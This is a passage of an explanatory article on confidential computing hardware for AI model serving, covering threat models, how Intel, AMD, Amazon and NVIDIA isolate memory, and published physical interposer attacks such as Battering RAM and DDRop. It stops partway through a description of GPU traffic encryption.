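# Confidential computing hardware as a basis for trust in AI model serving

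## What the hardware has to guarantee when a model runs on someone else's computer

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that protect data while a computer is processing it, even from the people who own and administer that computer. It suits any sensitive workload, and it matters for AI because companies often run their models on rented servers, where both the model and the text people send to it may be valuable or private.

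A language model consists of an architecture, which specifies the order of its mathematical operations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those operations and are produced by training. Inference is running the trained model on a user's input, called the prompt, to get an output. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the architecture can run the model without the company that paid to train it. Reading the prompts reveals what users typed, which may include source code, medical notes or a business plan.

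### Who wants to hide what from whom

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, distinguishes three parties to an inference computation. The model owner is usually the organisation that trained the model, though a firm that adapts another's model with proprietary data may own the result. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two parties. The data owner is the user, who wants to keep prompts and answers secret from the other two. The service provider runs the machines. It has no secrets of its own to protect here, but it wants to be able to assure the others that it cannot read theirs.

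The roles often overlap. A developer that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and service provider, so the user is the only outsider. If the developer installs the model in a customer's building, the customer both supplies the data and runs the machine, so only the weights need to be hidden.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting data and protecting the model as separate goals, and a system may pursue only one. A company that serves an openly published model has no weights to hide, but it may still protect users' data. A developer worried about theft could protect its weights while still reading every prompt. Users therefore learn little from the word "confidential" unless someone specifies whether the service protects their data, the model, or both.

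### Why the server needs plaintext

Inference mostly consists of multiplying numbers derived from the prompt by the model's weights, adding up the products, and passing the results to the next layer of the network. An ordinary cipher turns each number into bits that look random, and the product of two encrypted numbers has no useful relation to the product of the originals. So the server has to decrypt both the weights and the prompt before it can run the model.

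Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes two servers in the company's service that handle prompts in plaintext. The first receives the prompt and splits it into tokens, the word fragments a language model operates on. The second runs the model on specialised chips. Only the second handles sensitive weights.

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022) distinguishes three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit over a network, and in use. Companies commonly encrypt data in the first two states, using disk encryption for storage and protocols such as TLS, which secures ordinary web connections, for the network. Neither protects data once the server has decrypted it into working memory, where, on a conventional machine, whoever controls the operating system can read it. A prompt may be exposed this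 way for only seconds, but the model's weights can be exposed for as long as the model stays loaded, because the server needs them for every token it generates.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on numbers while they stay encrypted, would let the server work on prompts it cannot read, but it is still far too slow for the largest models. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports about two tokens per second from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and recommends the system for test data only. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user encrypts the prompt but the server keeps the weights in plaintext, so the encryption does little for the model owner.

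### The definition and the three properties

Confidential computing accepts that data must be in plaintext somewhere and tries to make that place very small and well guarded. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that includes chipmakers and cloud companies, defines the term as "the protection of data in use" through computation in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer whose code and data the hardware shields from all other software on the machine. The host is everything on the server outside the TEE: the operating system, the firmware settings, the hypervisor, and the people who administer them. The hypervisor is the software that creates and runs virtual machines so that several customers can share one server.

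The protection has to be built into hardware because each layer of software depends on the one below, and whoever controls a lower layer can usually get around protections in a higher one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a module in the operating system's kernel that isolates one program from the others, which a second kernel module could switch off. The Consortium argues that if the protection is in the chip, users don't have to trust the operating system vendor, the driver vendors, the service provider or its administrators. They still have to rely on the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, and they always have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

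Pattern Labs and Anthropic state three properties that a TEE must have:

1. The memory of the TEE is inaccessible to everything outside it, including the kernel of the operating system.
2. Debugging features such as breakpoints, traces and counters are off inside the TEE, so that nobody can monitor or alter the execution.
3. The TEE can produce a cryptographically signed proof that it is running the expected code.

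Each of them answers a different attack, and a provider's own staff could attempt all of these attacks on an ordinary server.

An administrator with full rights can tell the hypervisor to write the entire memory of a running virtual machine to a file. This is a routine maintenance function, but on an inference server the file would contain the model's weights and any prompts being processed. When the virtual machine runs as a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts its memory and controls access to it, so the file contains nothing readable.

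Even when the host cannot read a virtual machine's memory directly, it can still use the processor's debugging features to observe the software running inside. A breakpoint halts a program at a chosen instruction and gives control to whoever set it. If the hypervisor sets one immediately after the instruction that decrypts a prompt, the host can read the decrypted values from the processor's registers, which hold the data currently being processed. The host could also change a value before letting the machine continue, and so alter what the program does. The user might notice a short delay. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for debugging features to be disabled on the AI chips as well, where memory dumps and performance counters offer similar access.

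The remaining attack exploits the host's role in loading the software, and it leaves both of these protections intact. Reshetova and Bilbao note in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host typically supplies the firmware, bootloader, kernel and kernel settings when a protected virtual machine starts. A dishonest provider could add a few lines to the genuine inference program that send a copy of every prompt to an outside address, then start the altered version inside a correctly working TEE. The answers would look the same, and the hardware would protect the altered program just as it protects the genuine one.

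Signed proof of which code was loaded lets a user or key server detect an altered program, though it does not stop that program from running. As the code loads, the system computes a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement, which changes if even one byte of the code changes. The hardware then signs an attestation report that lists the measurements. If a measurement differs from the expected hash, the user can withhold the prompt, or the key server can withhold the decryption keys.

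The three properties depend on one another. Isolation without proof protects a program that nobody has identified. Proving which program is running isn't enough either, because without isolation the host can read its memory a moment later. A TEE running in debug mode can look normal at a glance, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if weights can be decrypted inside it, they can probably be decrypted outside it too.

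In its 2022 analysis, the Consortium requires a TEE to provide some assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. These are results, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the means of achieving them. The Consortium's list makes it clearer that the hardware must stop the host from changing memory as well as reading it. A host that could overwrite memory might change the program after its measurement, and the signed proof would then describe code that was no longer running.

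The 2022 analysis lists attestation among the features that a TEE "may also provide", even though its definition requires an attested environment. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) is firmer. It describes customers who move their work to protected virtual machines without checking an attestation report, and concludes that this does not meet the definition. The memory protection in these cases is real, but no mechanism would stop the customer's data from going to a machine where that protection is missing or misconfigured.

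### What the attacker can do

In their threat model for confidential computing, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker completely controls every machine and network in the system, including the server on which the TEE runs, but cannot reach inside the TEE. An outside hacker might gain this control, or an insider might already have it. Each of the three parties must also regard the other two as possible attackers.

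MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft from the American research organisation, lists the attacker's powers as full control over the hypervisor, the host operating system, the network and the disks, and the ability to start and stop virtual machines at will and manipulate their input and output. Reshetova and Bilbao add subtler attacks, in which the host gives the virtual machine a false time of day or feeds poor randomness to the generator it uses to make its keys. They also point out that there is value in not depending on the host even if it isn't malicious, because it is a very large body of software with many places to attack.

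The hardware does not guarantee availability. The host still allocates processor time, memory and bandwidth, and it can withhold them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that, on its hardware, the platform operator can power the machine off, block the network or refuse to launch the virtual machine. A chip probably could not prevent this, because someone else owns the power supply. This gap is tolerable for secrecy, because a server that is switched off reveals no prompts. A hospital that needs answers today would have to rely on a contract or a second supplier for that assurance.

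The hardware does not protect a program from its own faults. If the inference software inside the TEE has an exploitable bug, or writes prompts to an ordinary log file, the secrets get out even when every hardware feature works as designed. NVIDIA says its protection does not cover either case, or side channels, which are leaks through timing, access patterns and other by-products of computation.

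Published threat models disagree about physical attacks. The Consortium's 2022 analysis includes basic ones: pulling out memory modules to read them while they are cold, monitoring the wires between chips, and plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes only sophisticated attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip open and probing it. MITRE's draft excludes all physical attacks and leaves them to the cloud provider's security controls. The Consortium's 2026 paper falls somewhere between the two, stating that confidential computing does not stop all physical attacks and depends partly on the data centre's security.

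MITRE's list of adversaries includes a malicious insider at the cloud provider, yet the same document relies on that provider to guard the building. These assumptions are consistent only if the insider attacks through software and never gets physical access to the servers. That is a reasonable assumption for many customers, but probably not for the most valuable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND study of model theft that defines five levels of security. The top two are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states, and at those levels RAND requires a TEE with protections against physical attack.

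The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to reduce the platform owner's access until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". It does not promise absolute security, and it concedes that a nation state may judge viability differently.

### The main hardware, and how much goes inside

A handful of products account for most of the TEEs that matter for AI:

- Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects a portion of a single program on an Intel processor.
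- Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) protects a whole virtual machine.
- AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protects a whole virtual machine on AMD's server processors.
- AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, which Amazon's own Nitro hardware and hypervisor separate from the customer's other software.
- NVIDIA GPUs since the Hopper generation, which began with the H100, extend the protection to the chips that do most of the arithmetic in inference.

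Amazon's Nitro fits the general threat model least well. Its hypervisor enforces the isolation and participates in the attestation, so it is part of the trusted computing base. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the customer can assume the hypervisor is hostile. Nitro may be enough for a customer worried about a rogue administrator, but it offers less to one who does not want to trust Amazon itself.

Hazy Research, a Stanford group, built a private chat system on the H100 GPU. The group's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that a program on the CPU launches the GPU's work and handles prompts and weights in plaintext. In that design, the CPU therefore needs its own TEE.

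The other large difference among these products is how much software each TEE contains. An SGX TEE contains one program, or just the sensitive part of one. The operating system stays outside, so there is little code to trust or inspect. However, developers have to adapt their software, because a program normally relies on the operating system for every file and network connection, and under SGX the operating system is untrusted.

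A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE, and it is the most common form of TEE according to the Consortium's 2026 paper. It contains the operating system and everything installed on it, so existing software runs with little or no change. This is very convenient for AI because an inference server needs GPU drivers and large libraries that nobody would want to rewrite. But all the code inside the VM becomes part of the trusted computing base. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that the operating system and its services give an attacker more to target than a leaner TEE would, and a flaw in any of them could expose the memory that the hardware protects from the host.

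## How the processor keeps the host out of memory

An attacker can reach a server's memory through software running on the processor, or by physically tapping the wires between the processor and the memory modules. Confidential computing hardware counters software attacks with access control: the processor checks each use of memory and keeps other programs out of a TEE. It counters physical tapping by encrypting data before they leave the processor chip. Wilke's doctoral dissertation describes this division for Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, although on AMD's chips encryption also helps to stop software attacks.

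Encryption and access control can't replace each other. The processor keeps recently used data in caches, small fast memories on the chip, and a technical paper on memory protection from Intel (2026) notes that this data stays in plaintext. Encryption at the edge of the chip therefore can't separate two programs that share a cache. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that in SGX one key encrypts the memory of every SGX program on the machine, and only access control keeps those programs apart. Access control has no effect on a device attached to the memory wires, because that device's reads and writes never pass through the processor.

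### A forbidden read on an AMD server

Suppose a confidential VM on an AMD server holds a user's prompt, and an administrator orders the hypervisor to read it.

The hypervisor decides where the VM's data are stored in physical memory. Memory is divided into fixed-size blocks called pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. A program in the VM uses virtual addresses. The VM's operating system keeps page tables that translate these into what the VM treats as physical addresses, and the hypervisor keeps a second set, called nested page tables, that translate those into real locations in the memory modules. The hypervisor needs control over memory placement to divide memory among customers, but on an ordinary server it could also look up the page that holds the prompt and read it.

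Under SEV-SNP, the same read returns ciphertext. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) traces this to the AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM processor on the same chip that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. When the VM launched, the secure processor generated a random AES key for it and loaded the key into the memory controller, which handles traffic to the memory modules. The hypervisor runs on the main cores and cannot access that key, whatever its privileges. Two VMs that start from identical images still get different keys. Newer AMD chips also offer ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading even the ciphertext.

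Encryption keeps the hypervisor from reading the prompt, while SEV-SNP's access control mainly keeps it from writing to or rearranging the VM's memory. The central component of this access control is the Reverse Map Table, which records, for each page of physical memory, who owns the page and the address at which it should appear to that owner. If the hypervisor tries to write to the page that holds the prompt, the processor checks the table and refuses the write because the page belongs to the VM.

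The hypervisor could also leave the page alone and edit its nested page tables so that the VM's address leads to another page, perhaps one with an older copy of the same data. Encryption would not prevent this, because the hypervisor can choose which ciphertext the VM receives without decrypting it. But the processor also checks the Reverse Map Table when the VM uses its own memory. The substituted page doesn't match its entry in the table, so the VM gets a fault that it can detect.

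A VM's registers also need protection, because the VM regularly stops running and hands control to the hypervisor, for instance when it needs a disk or network operation. When it does, the processor saves the registers to a page encrypted with the VM's key, and the Reverse Map Table prevents the hypervisor from changing that page. The hypervisor learns why the VM stopped and receives any data the VM deliberately shares for the operation.

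All of this depends on the secure processor setting up the table correctly when the server starts. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious software can divert that step through the chip's internal wiring, the Infinity Fabric.

### The same read under Intel TDX

Intel's TDX module is trusted firmware that sits between the hypervisor and the protected VM. It runs in a processor mode called SEAM (Secure Arbitration Mode), and only the module can edit the Secure Extended Page Tables, which map the VM's private memory and are stored in memory encrypted with the VM's own key. The hypervisor still controls how much memory a VM gets, but it must call the module to add each page and cannot later change a page's mapping without going through it.

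To read the prompt, the hypervisor must send the memory controller an address. On Intel's chips, the upper bits of that address contain a key number, which selects the key the controller uses. If the hypervisor puts the VM's private key number in those bits, the processor rejects the address, because private key numbers can be used only in SEAM mode.

The hypervisor can instead send the same address with its own key number. The controller then fetches the 64-byte line and checks an ownership bit, which records whether the last write used a TDX key number. The bit is set, so the controller returns a fixed pattern instead of the contents. Intel says this is meant to keep the host from seeing even the ciphertext.

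AMD's processors block the host from writing to the VM's memory. Intel's memory controller does not check ownership when the host overwrites a whole line, so the host can destroy part of a prompt. But the write clears the line's ownership bit, and when the VM next reads the line, it receives the fixed pattern and an error signal. Under both designs, a host working through software cannot change the data without the VM finding out.

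### Nitro isolates without an independent check

In AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base, so whether someone can read an enclave's memory depends on who they are. A customer's own administrator cannot read it from the customer's ordinary virtual machine, because the hypervisor gives that machine no access to the enclave's memory.

Nitro's isolation has no separate mechanism to stop the hypervisor itself from reading protected memory, whereas SEV-SNP and TDX have one in silicon or in firmware that the cloud provider did not write. Hypervisor isolation also does not stop someone from reading data directly from the memory modules. Protection there depends on whether the server's processor encrypts its memory.

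### What encryption does at the memory chips

Only the encryption protects against someone tapping the memory wires, because the Reverse Map Table and the ownership bit do not stop that attack. The exact form of the encryption therefore matters a great deal.

Intel uses a standard method called AES-XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. For each block the memory controller computes

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

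where P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, E is AES encryption with the VM's key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits by flipping each bit of one wherever the other has a 1. T is called the tweak, and the controller derives it by encrypting the block's physical address with a further key. Because of the tweak, the same sentence stored at two addresses produces two unrelated ciphertexts, and an observer cannot spot repeated text by looking for repeated patterns across memory. The method is also fast and takes no extra space, since each 16-byte block becomes exactly 16 bytes of ciphertext.

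The weakness is that nothing in the formula changes with time, so if the VM writes the same value to the same address twice under the same key, the ciphertext is the same both times. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic.

A program might record the result of a medical test as 0 or 1, always at the same address and in an otherwise empty block. Only two ciphertexts can then appear there, so someone watching the memory wires can see whether a patient's result matches the previous one. If the observer knows a single result, perhaps because they submitted their own sample, they can label both ciphertexts and read every later result without learning anything about the key.

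Dictionaries quickly become impractical as the number of possible values grows. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might store each token of a prompt as a 4-byte number. Four tokens then share a block, which allows 10²⁰ combinations. That is too many to list in full, although an observer could still recognise a few stock phrases that appear at a fixed place. Model weights are also a poor target, because the server writes them into memory once and then only reads them. The observer sees only one ciphertext per block and has nothing to compare it with. Intel accordingly describes AES-XTS as protecting against attackers who see the ciphertext once, such as a thief who pulls out a memory module, but not against those who watch while the data change.

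Software can reduce the problem by mixing random bits into sensitive blocks. Intel points out that doing this once only makes the dictionary larger, and that the program has to change the random bits on every write, which takes additional storage. On older AMD chips the hypervisor could also read ciphertext, and Asad and colleagues report that researchers used this to build practical attacks that needed only software. This is why AMD added ciphertext hiding and Intel returns a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. Neither feature stops a device attached to the memory wires from reading ciphertext, and the physical attacks WireTap and TEE.fail did this to target secrets such as the keys that sign attestation reports.

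### Freshness, and why large memories lost it

An attacker who places a device on the memory wires can interfere with the traffic as well as observe it. Memory protection can provide three distinct guarantees. Confidentiality means that outsiders who obtain the contents of memory cannot learn the plaintext. Memory integrity means that the hardware blocks or detects changes made from outside. Freshness means that a read returns the latest value written rather than an older valid one.

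Freshness is the least familiar property, and it is easy to overlook because stale data look valid. Suppose a VM keeps a list of users who may see a set of private documents, and on Tuesday it removes a dismissed employee. If an attacker puts Monday's ciphertext back at the same address, it decrypts correctly to Monday's list. The employee then has access again, although nobody has forged data or broken the cipher.

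Access control stops other programs from writing to the VM's pages or swapping them, so whatever the VM wrote last is still there. This is enough against an attacker who has only software, and it adds almost no overhead. Guaranteeing the same against a device on the memory wires requires cryptography, which adds much more overhead.

The usual first step is a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that the processor computes from the data with a secret key and stores next to the data. On each read, the processor recomputes the code and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who alters the data can't produce the matching code. But as *SecDDR* (2022) explains, a MAC doesn't stop a replay, in which the attacker records 64 bytes of data with their 8-byte code and later puts both back. The code still matches because the processor computed it from that same data.

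The processor therefore has to store something that the attacker can't roll back. It can keep a counter for every line of memory and include the counter in the MAC, so that each write makes earlier codes invalid. There are far too many counters to fit on the chip, and an attacker can replay any that sit in ordinary memory, so the processor protects them with an integrity tree. Each group of counters is protected by counters one level up, and the levels continue until the top one, the root, is small enough to stay on the chip. To check a line, the processor works its way up the tree to the root. If an attacker restores an old line with its old code and old counter, the check fails further up the tree, because the attacker can't roll back the root.

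The memory encryption engine in Intel's original SGX encrypted a small protected region of memory and detected attempts to alter its contents or replace them with older copies. These guarantees applied even against someone with access to the memory modules.

Johnson and colleagues, who worked at Intel, explain why the company dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Intel had expected developers to put small pieces of sensitive code inside SGX, but they had started putting whole applications there. In Intel's design, each additional level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so a tree that covers 128 megabytes needs four more levels to cover 512 gigabytes. The tree itself takes up memory, and a read may have to fetch several of its levels before the processor can trust the data. Caching helps, but Intel decided that it could not recover enough of the lost speed.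 Without the tree, the remaining overhead is a small encryption delay on each access.

Intel disclosed in the 2021 paper that the newer SGX no longer has integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. To keep malicious software out without the tree, Intel added a bit to each line of memory to mark whether it belongs to SGX, and firmware that checks for aliases at startup. An alias is a second address for the same physical location, which a program could use to get around the access checks. Intel kept replay protection on the link between two processors in the same server, which needs no tree because the hardware only has to number messages as they pass.

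All of these designs aim to provide confidentiality, integrity and freshness against hostile software. Against an attacker at the memory wires they differ:

| Design | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SGX on large servers | Partial | No | No |
| TDX, logical integrity (default) | Partial | No | No |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity (optional) | Partial | Partial | No |
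| AMD SEV-SNP | Partial | No | No |

The Intel entries follow the company's own ratings, and confidentiality is rated "partial" because of the dictionary problem. The AMD entries follow from Wilke's description of current server TEEs as using deterministic encryption without integrity or freshness protection.

### Battering RAM

In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed Battering RAM, an attack that exploits these gaps with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. SecurityWeek put the cost of the board at $50. For some years before that, exploiting the gaps had seemed to require a well-equipped laboratory.

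Battering RAM followed an earlier attack, BadRAM, which created aliases with about $10 of equipment. Vendors responded by checking for aliases at startup, and Asad and colleagues note that AMD's attestation reports now show whether the check has finished. This check can only find aliases that exist at startup, and the Battering RAM board passes signals through normally at first. Later, it "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations", according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

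Intel acknowledges that the method gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. This is probably partly because SGX uses a single key for all its programs, so ciphertext taken from a victim can decrypt properly for an attacker's program on the same machine. SEV-SNP gives each VM its own key, which prevents this kind of decryption but not corruption or replay.

Battering RAM works only with DDR4, an older generation of server memory. It does not affect TDX, which arrived with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors and their DDR5 memory. DDR5 also has a redesigned command format that makes this kind of address swapping impractical. For about a year, customers could hope that newer servers were free of the problem.

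### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) ended that hope in September 2026. It describes an interposer for DDR5 that suppresses selected writes instead of redirecting addresses. The interposer causes the memory module to discard a write as faulty and keeps the module's error report from reaching the processor. The old contents stay in memory, and the processor continues as though it had replaced them.

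The parts cost $159 per device when the researchers built ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs one visit of a few minutes to install the board, and must also control the host's software, including the hypervisor and the startup firmware. The rest of the attack happens in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they required bulky equipment and a slower memory bus that an operator might have noticed. DDRop runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

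The attack on TDX targets the protected page tables. When the TDX module sets up a new table, it first writes empty entries to clear the page. If those writes don't take effect, the page keeps whatever the attacker put there earlier, and the module treats it as a genuine page table. The team reports that this step works every time. It lets an attacker's VM map its own memory onto any physical address in the server, including addresses that belong to other customers' VMs and to the TDX module's records about those VMs.

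De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two consequences. In one, the attacker switches a victim's VM into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read the VM's memory in plaintext. The VM's settings are encrypted under a key the attacker lacks, so anything the attacker writes over them decrypts to random noise. But the debug setting is a single bit, which random noise sets half the time, so a few attempts should be enough. The attacker then copies the VM's memory and restores the original settings, and the VM keeps running with a normal attestation status. On an inference server, the copy would contain any prompts and weights in the VM's memory at that moment.

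The attacker can also fill their own VM with malicious code and overwrite the record of which code it started with, putting in the measurement of a legitimate program. Genuine hardware then signs a report containing the false measurement, so even a user who checks the report carefully would send their prompt to the wrong program.

DDRop has milder effects on AMD. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that it can interfere with SEV-SNP machines, which also lack freshness, but they report the debug-mode and forged-measurement results for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the impact on SEV-SNP more limited and says that no simple software patch can fix the underlying weakness on either company's chips.

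### How far Intel's stronger mode helps

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity setting adds a message authentication code (MAC) to every 64-byte line of memory. Intel offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores, and recommended it as additional protection after Battering RAM. Whether it also stops DDRop depends on what the MAC covers.

The processor uses a secret key to compute a message authentication code (MAC) from the ciphertext, the ownership bit and the tweak, which depends on the VM's encryption key and the physical address. Altered data therefore fails the check, as does data moved from another address or written under another VM's key. Old data restored to the same address under the same key still passes, because its old MAC is restored with it.

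Because of this distinction, the stronger mode stops one of the two DDRop attacks but not the other. Switching a victim into debug mode means writing to the victim's settings under the attacker's key, which the stronger mode detects. Reading or corrupting other customers' memory fails for the same reason, and the researchers showed those results only in the default mode. Forging a measurement still works because the attacker is changing the record of their own VM under their own key, so every code the processor checks is valid. The stronger mode therefore helps protect a customer whose VM is already running, but not one who is relying on an attestation report to decide where to send a secret.

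The code is only 28 or 29 bits long (Intel's paper gives both figures), so a random guess succeeds once in about 268 million or 537 million tries. Other MACs are often 64 bits or longer. Intel keeps this one short because it is stored in the memory that servers set aside for correcting errors. That avoids extra memory traffic but leaves less room for error correction, making the server somewhat less reliable, which may be one reason operators leave the mode off.

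Guessing is still hard in practice, because the next read after a wrong guess returns the fixed pattern and an error. If the TDX module reads the damaged line, the processor shuts down SEAM mode. If the error is in a VM's own data, the module determines the response. Suppose an attacker needed one minute to restart the target after each wrong guess. Guessing a 28-bit code would then take about 510 years on average with one machine, or six months with a thousand machines in parallel. The length of the code doesn't affect DDRop, because a replay involves no guessing.

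### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD both say that their products do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for Battering RAM and WireTap, and said it had already stated the limits in its 2021 paper. When TEE.fail extended the passive attacks to DDR5, Intel kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. According to SC Media, both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

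The vendors have a fair defense, since Intel made clear in its 2021 comparison of memory protections that the newer SGX did not detect replays at the memory modules. Asad and colleagues also defend the boundary, arguing that the interposer attacks confirm where the designers drew it. They acknowledge, however, a tension already visible in MITRE's draft, which is that the customer has to trust the cloud company to guard the building while distrusting it as operator of the hypervisor.

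Critics object that vendors and cloud companies don't sell the technology this way. De Meulemeester and colleagues answer the physical-access objection by pointing out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list people who could reach a server: technicians and contractors with rack access, someone who plants a board or swaps a memory module during shipping, and authorities who can force the operator to let them in. KU Leuven quotes Jo Van Bulck, who worked on both attacks, as saying that even the most advanced technologies remain vulnerable to an attacker with "limited physical access to a server's motherboard".

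The falling cost strengthens the critics' position. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis covered basic physical attacks and excluded long, invasive ones. A $159 board that a technician can fit in minutes is much closer to the basic kind. The gap is therefore hard to dismiss as out of scope by the industry's own 2022 standard, even though each manufacturer's technical documents exclude it.

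In practice the two positions lead to similar advice. Intel says that customers should understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected, and that operators can help by showing which platform certificates belong to machines under their control. A customer could then refuse to send data to a server in an unknown building. The customer must still trust the operator, but fewer people are in a position to steal the data. Without confidential computing, anyone with administrator rights on the host might copy a prompt from anywhere in the world. Confidential computing means that, software flaws aside, the attacker also needs someone with physical access to the server.

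The value of this access depends on what the server holds. A thief who wants prompts has to keep the access for as long as users keep typing, and every additional day brings a risk that someone finds the board. A thief who wants the weights needs only one complete copy, and the weights are the same on every server that runs the model. A model owner therefore has to find out how well the operator guards the least protected building that receives the weights, which can't be determined from any setting in the processor.

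## Extending the protection to the GPU, and what it costs in speed

A confidential VM protects data only while it stays in the processor and its memory. Most inference computation happens on a separate device, usually a GPU with its own memory. The weights and every prompt have to reach that device over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the devices plugged into a server. SEV-SNP and TDX normally treat such devices as part of the host. They keep the GPU out of the VM's private memory, but they can't protect data that the VM has already sent to the GPU.

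This causes little trouble with disks and network cards, because the VM can encrypt its data first and the device only has to store or forward it, but a GPU has to compute on the data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that code and data must be in GPU memory in plaintext before the GPU can run anything. On an ordinary server the host can read that memory, because a PCIe device exposes its memory and control registers at addresses the host can access. An administrator could copy out the weights this way even while the confidential VM worked as designed.

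### Two ways to cover an accelerator

One approach is to build the protection into the accelerator. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key, encryption hardware and a firewall around its memory, and the confidential VM checks the chip before sending it anything. The alternative is to leave the accelerator without built-in protection and connect it to the processor's TEE, so that trusted components on the processor's side control who can reach the accelerator and what runs on it.

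Bridging is attractive because it requires no changes to the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe several research designs that use it. HIX changes the connection between the processor and its devices, SAGE uses a program inside Intel SGX to check what the GPU is running, and Honeycomb analyses each GPU program before it loads.

The weakness is that the plaintext ends up in an accelerator that cannot protect it. The bridge therefore has to block every route into the accelerator, and some of those routes are physical. HIX, for example, does not protect against hardware attacks on the PCIe connection or GPU memory.

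Native support can close these gaps, but in practice only the manufacturer can provide it. Graviton, a research design from 2018, required changes to the part of the GPU that processes commands. Its designers could test it only in emulation, because NVIDIA's chips are proprietary. NVIDIA later shipped the first commercial GPU with native support, the H100.

An H100 still depends on the processor's TEE, because the confidential VM has the privileges needed to configure the GPU. Attacks on the processor, such as DDRop, therefore matter even when most of the model sits in GPU memory.

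### A prompt's path through an H100

The H100 must start in confidential mode before it receives any prompt. The host requests this mode, which takes effect when the GPU resets. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the reset locks the GPU's memory until the firmware has erased it, which prevents one customer from reading what another left behind. The firmware also sets up the firewall at this point.

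The driver inside the VM then opens a session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. Because every message between them passes through the host, the driver and the GPU use a Diffie–Hellman key exchange to establish a shared secret. In its simplest form, both sides know a public number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, while the GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at gᵃᵇ. The calculation uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly recover a from gᵃ, so a host that records both messages still cannot work out gᵃᵇ. The exchange doesn't prove that a real GPU is at the other end, so the driver relies on the GPU's certificate and attestation report for that.

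The two sides use this one secret to derive separate keys for different jobs. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, which move data into and out of GPU memory. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys: one per direction for ordinary programs, and one per direction for the drivers in the operating system's kernel.

Once the user has checked the attestation report and marked the GPU as ready, a prompt takes the following path:

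1. The user's encrypted message reaches the confidential VM. The inference program decrypts it in private memory and splits it into tokens.
2. Software on the processor encrypts the tokens with a method called AES-GCM and copies the ciphertext into a bounce buffer. This is shared memory outside the TEE, which the GPU can read and so can the host.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it.
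4. The copy engine writes the plaintext into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory behind the firewall.
5. The GPU runs the model. A copy engine then encrypts the result and places it in a bounce buffer, and software in the VM checks and decrypts it.

The weights travel the same way when the server loads the model.

AES-GCM protects this traffic better than the deterministic AES-XTS protects the processor's memory modules, because it takes an extra input, the initialisation vector (IV), which changes with every message. For block number i of a message,

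Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(IV, i)

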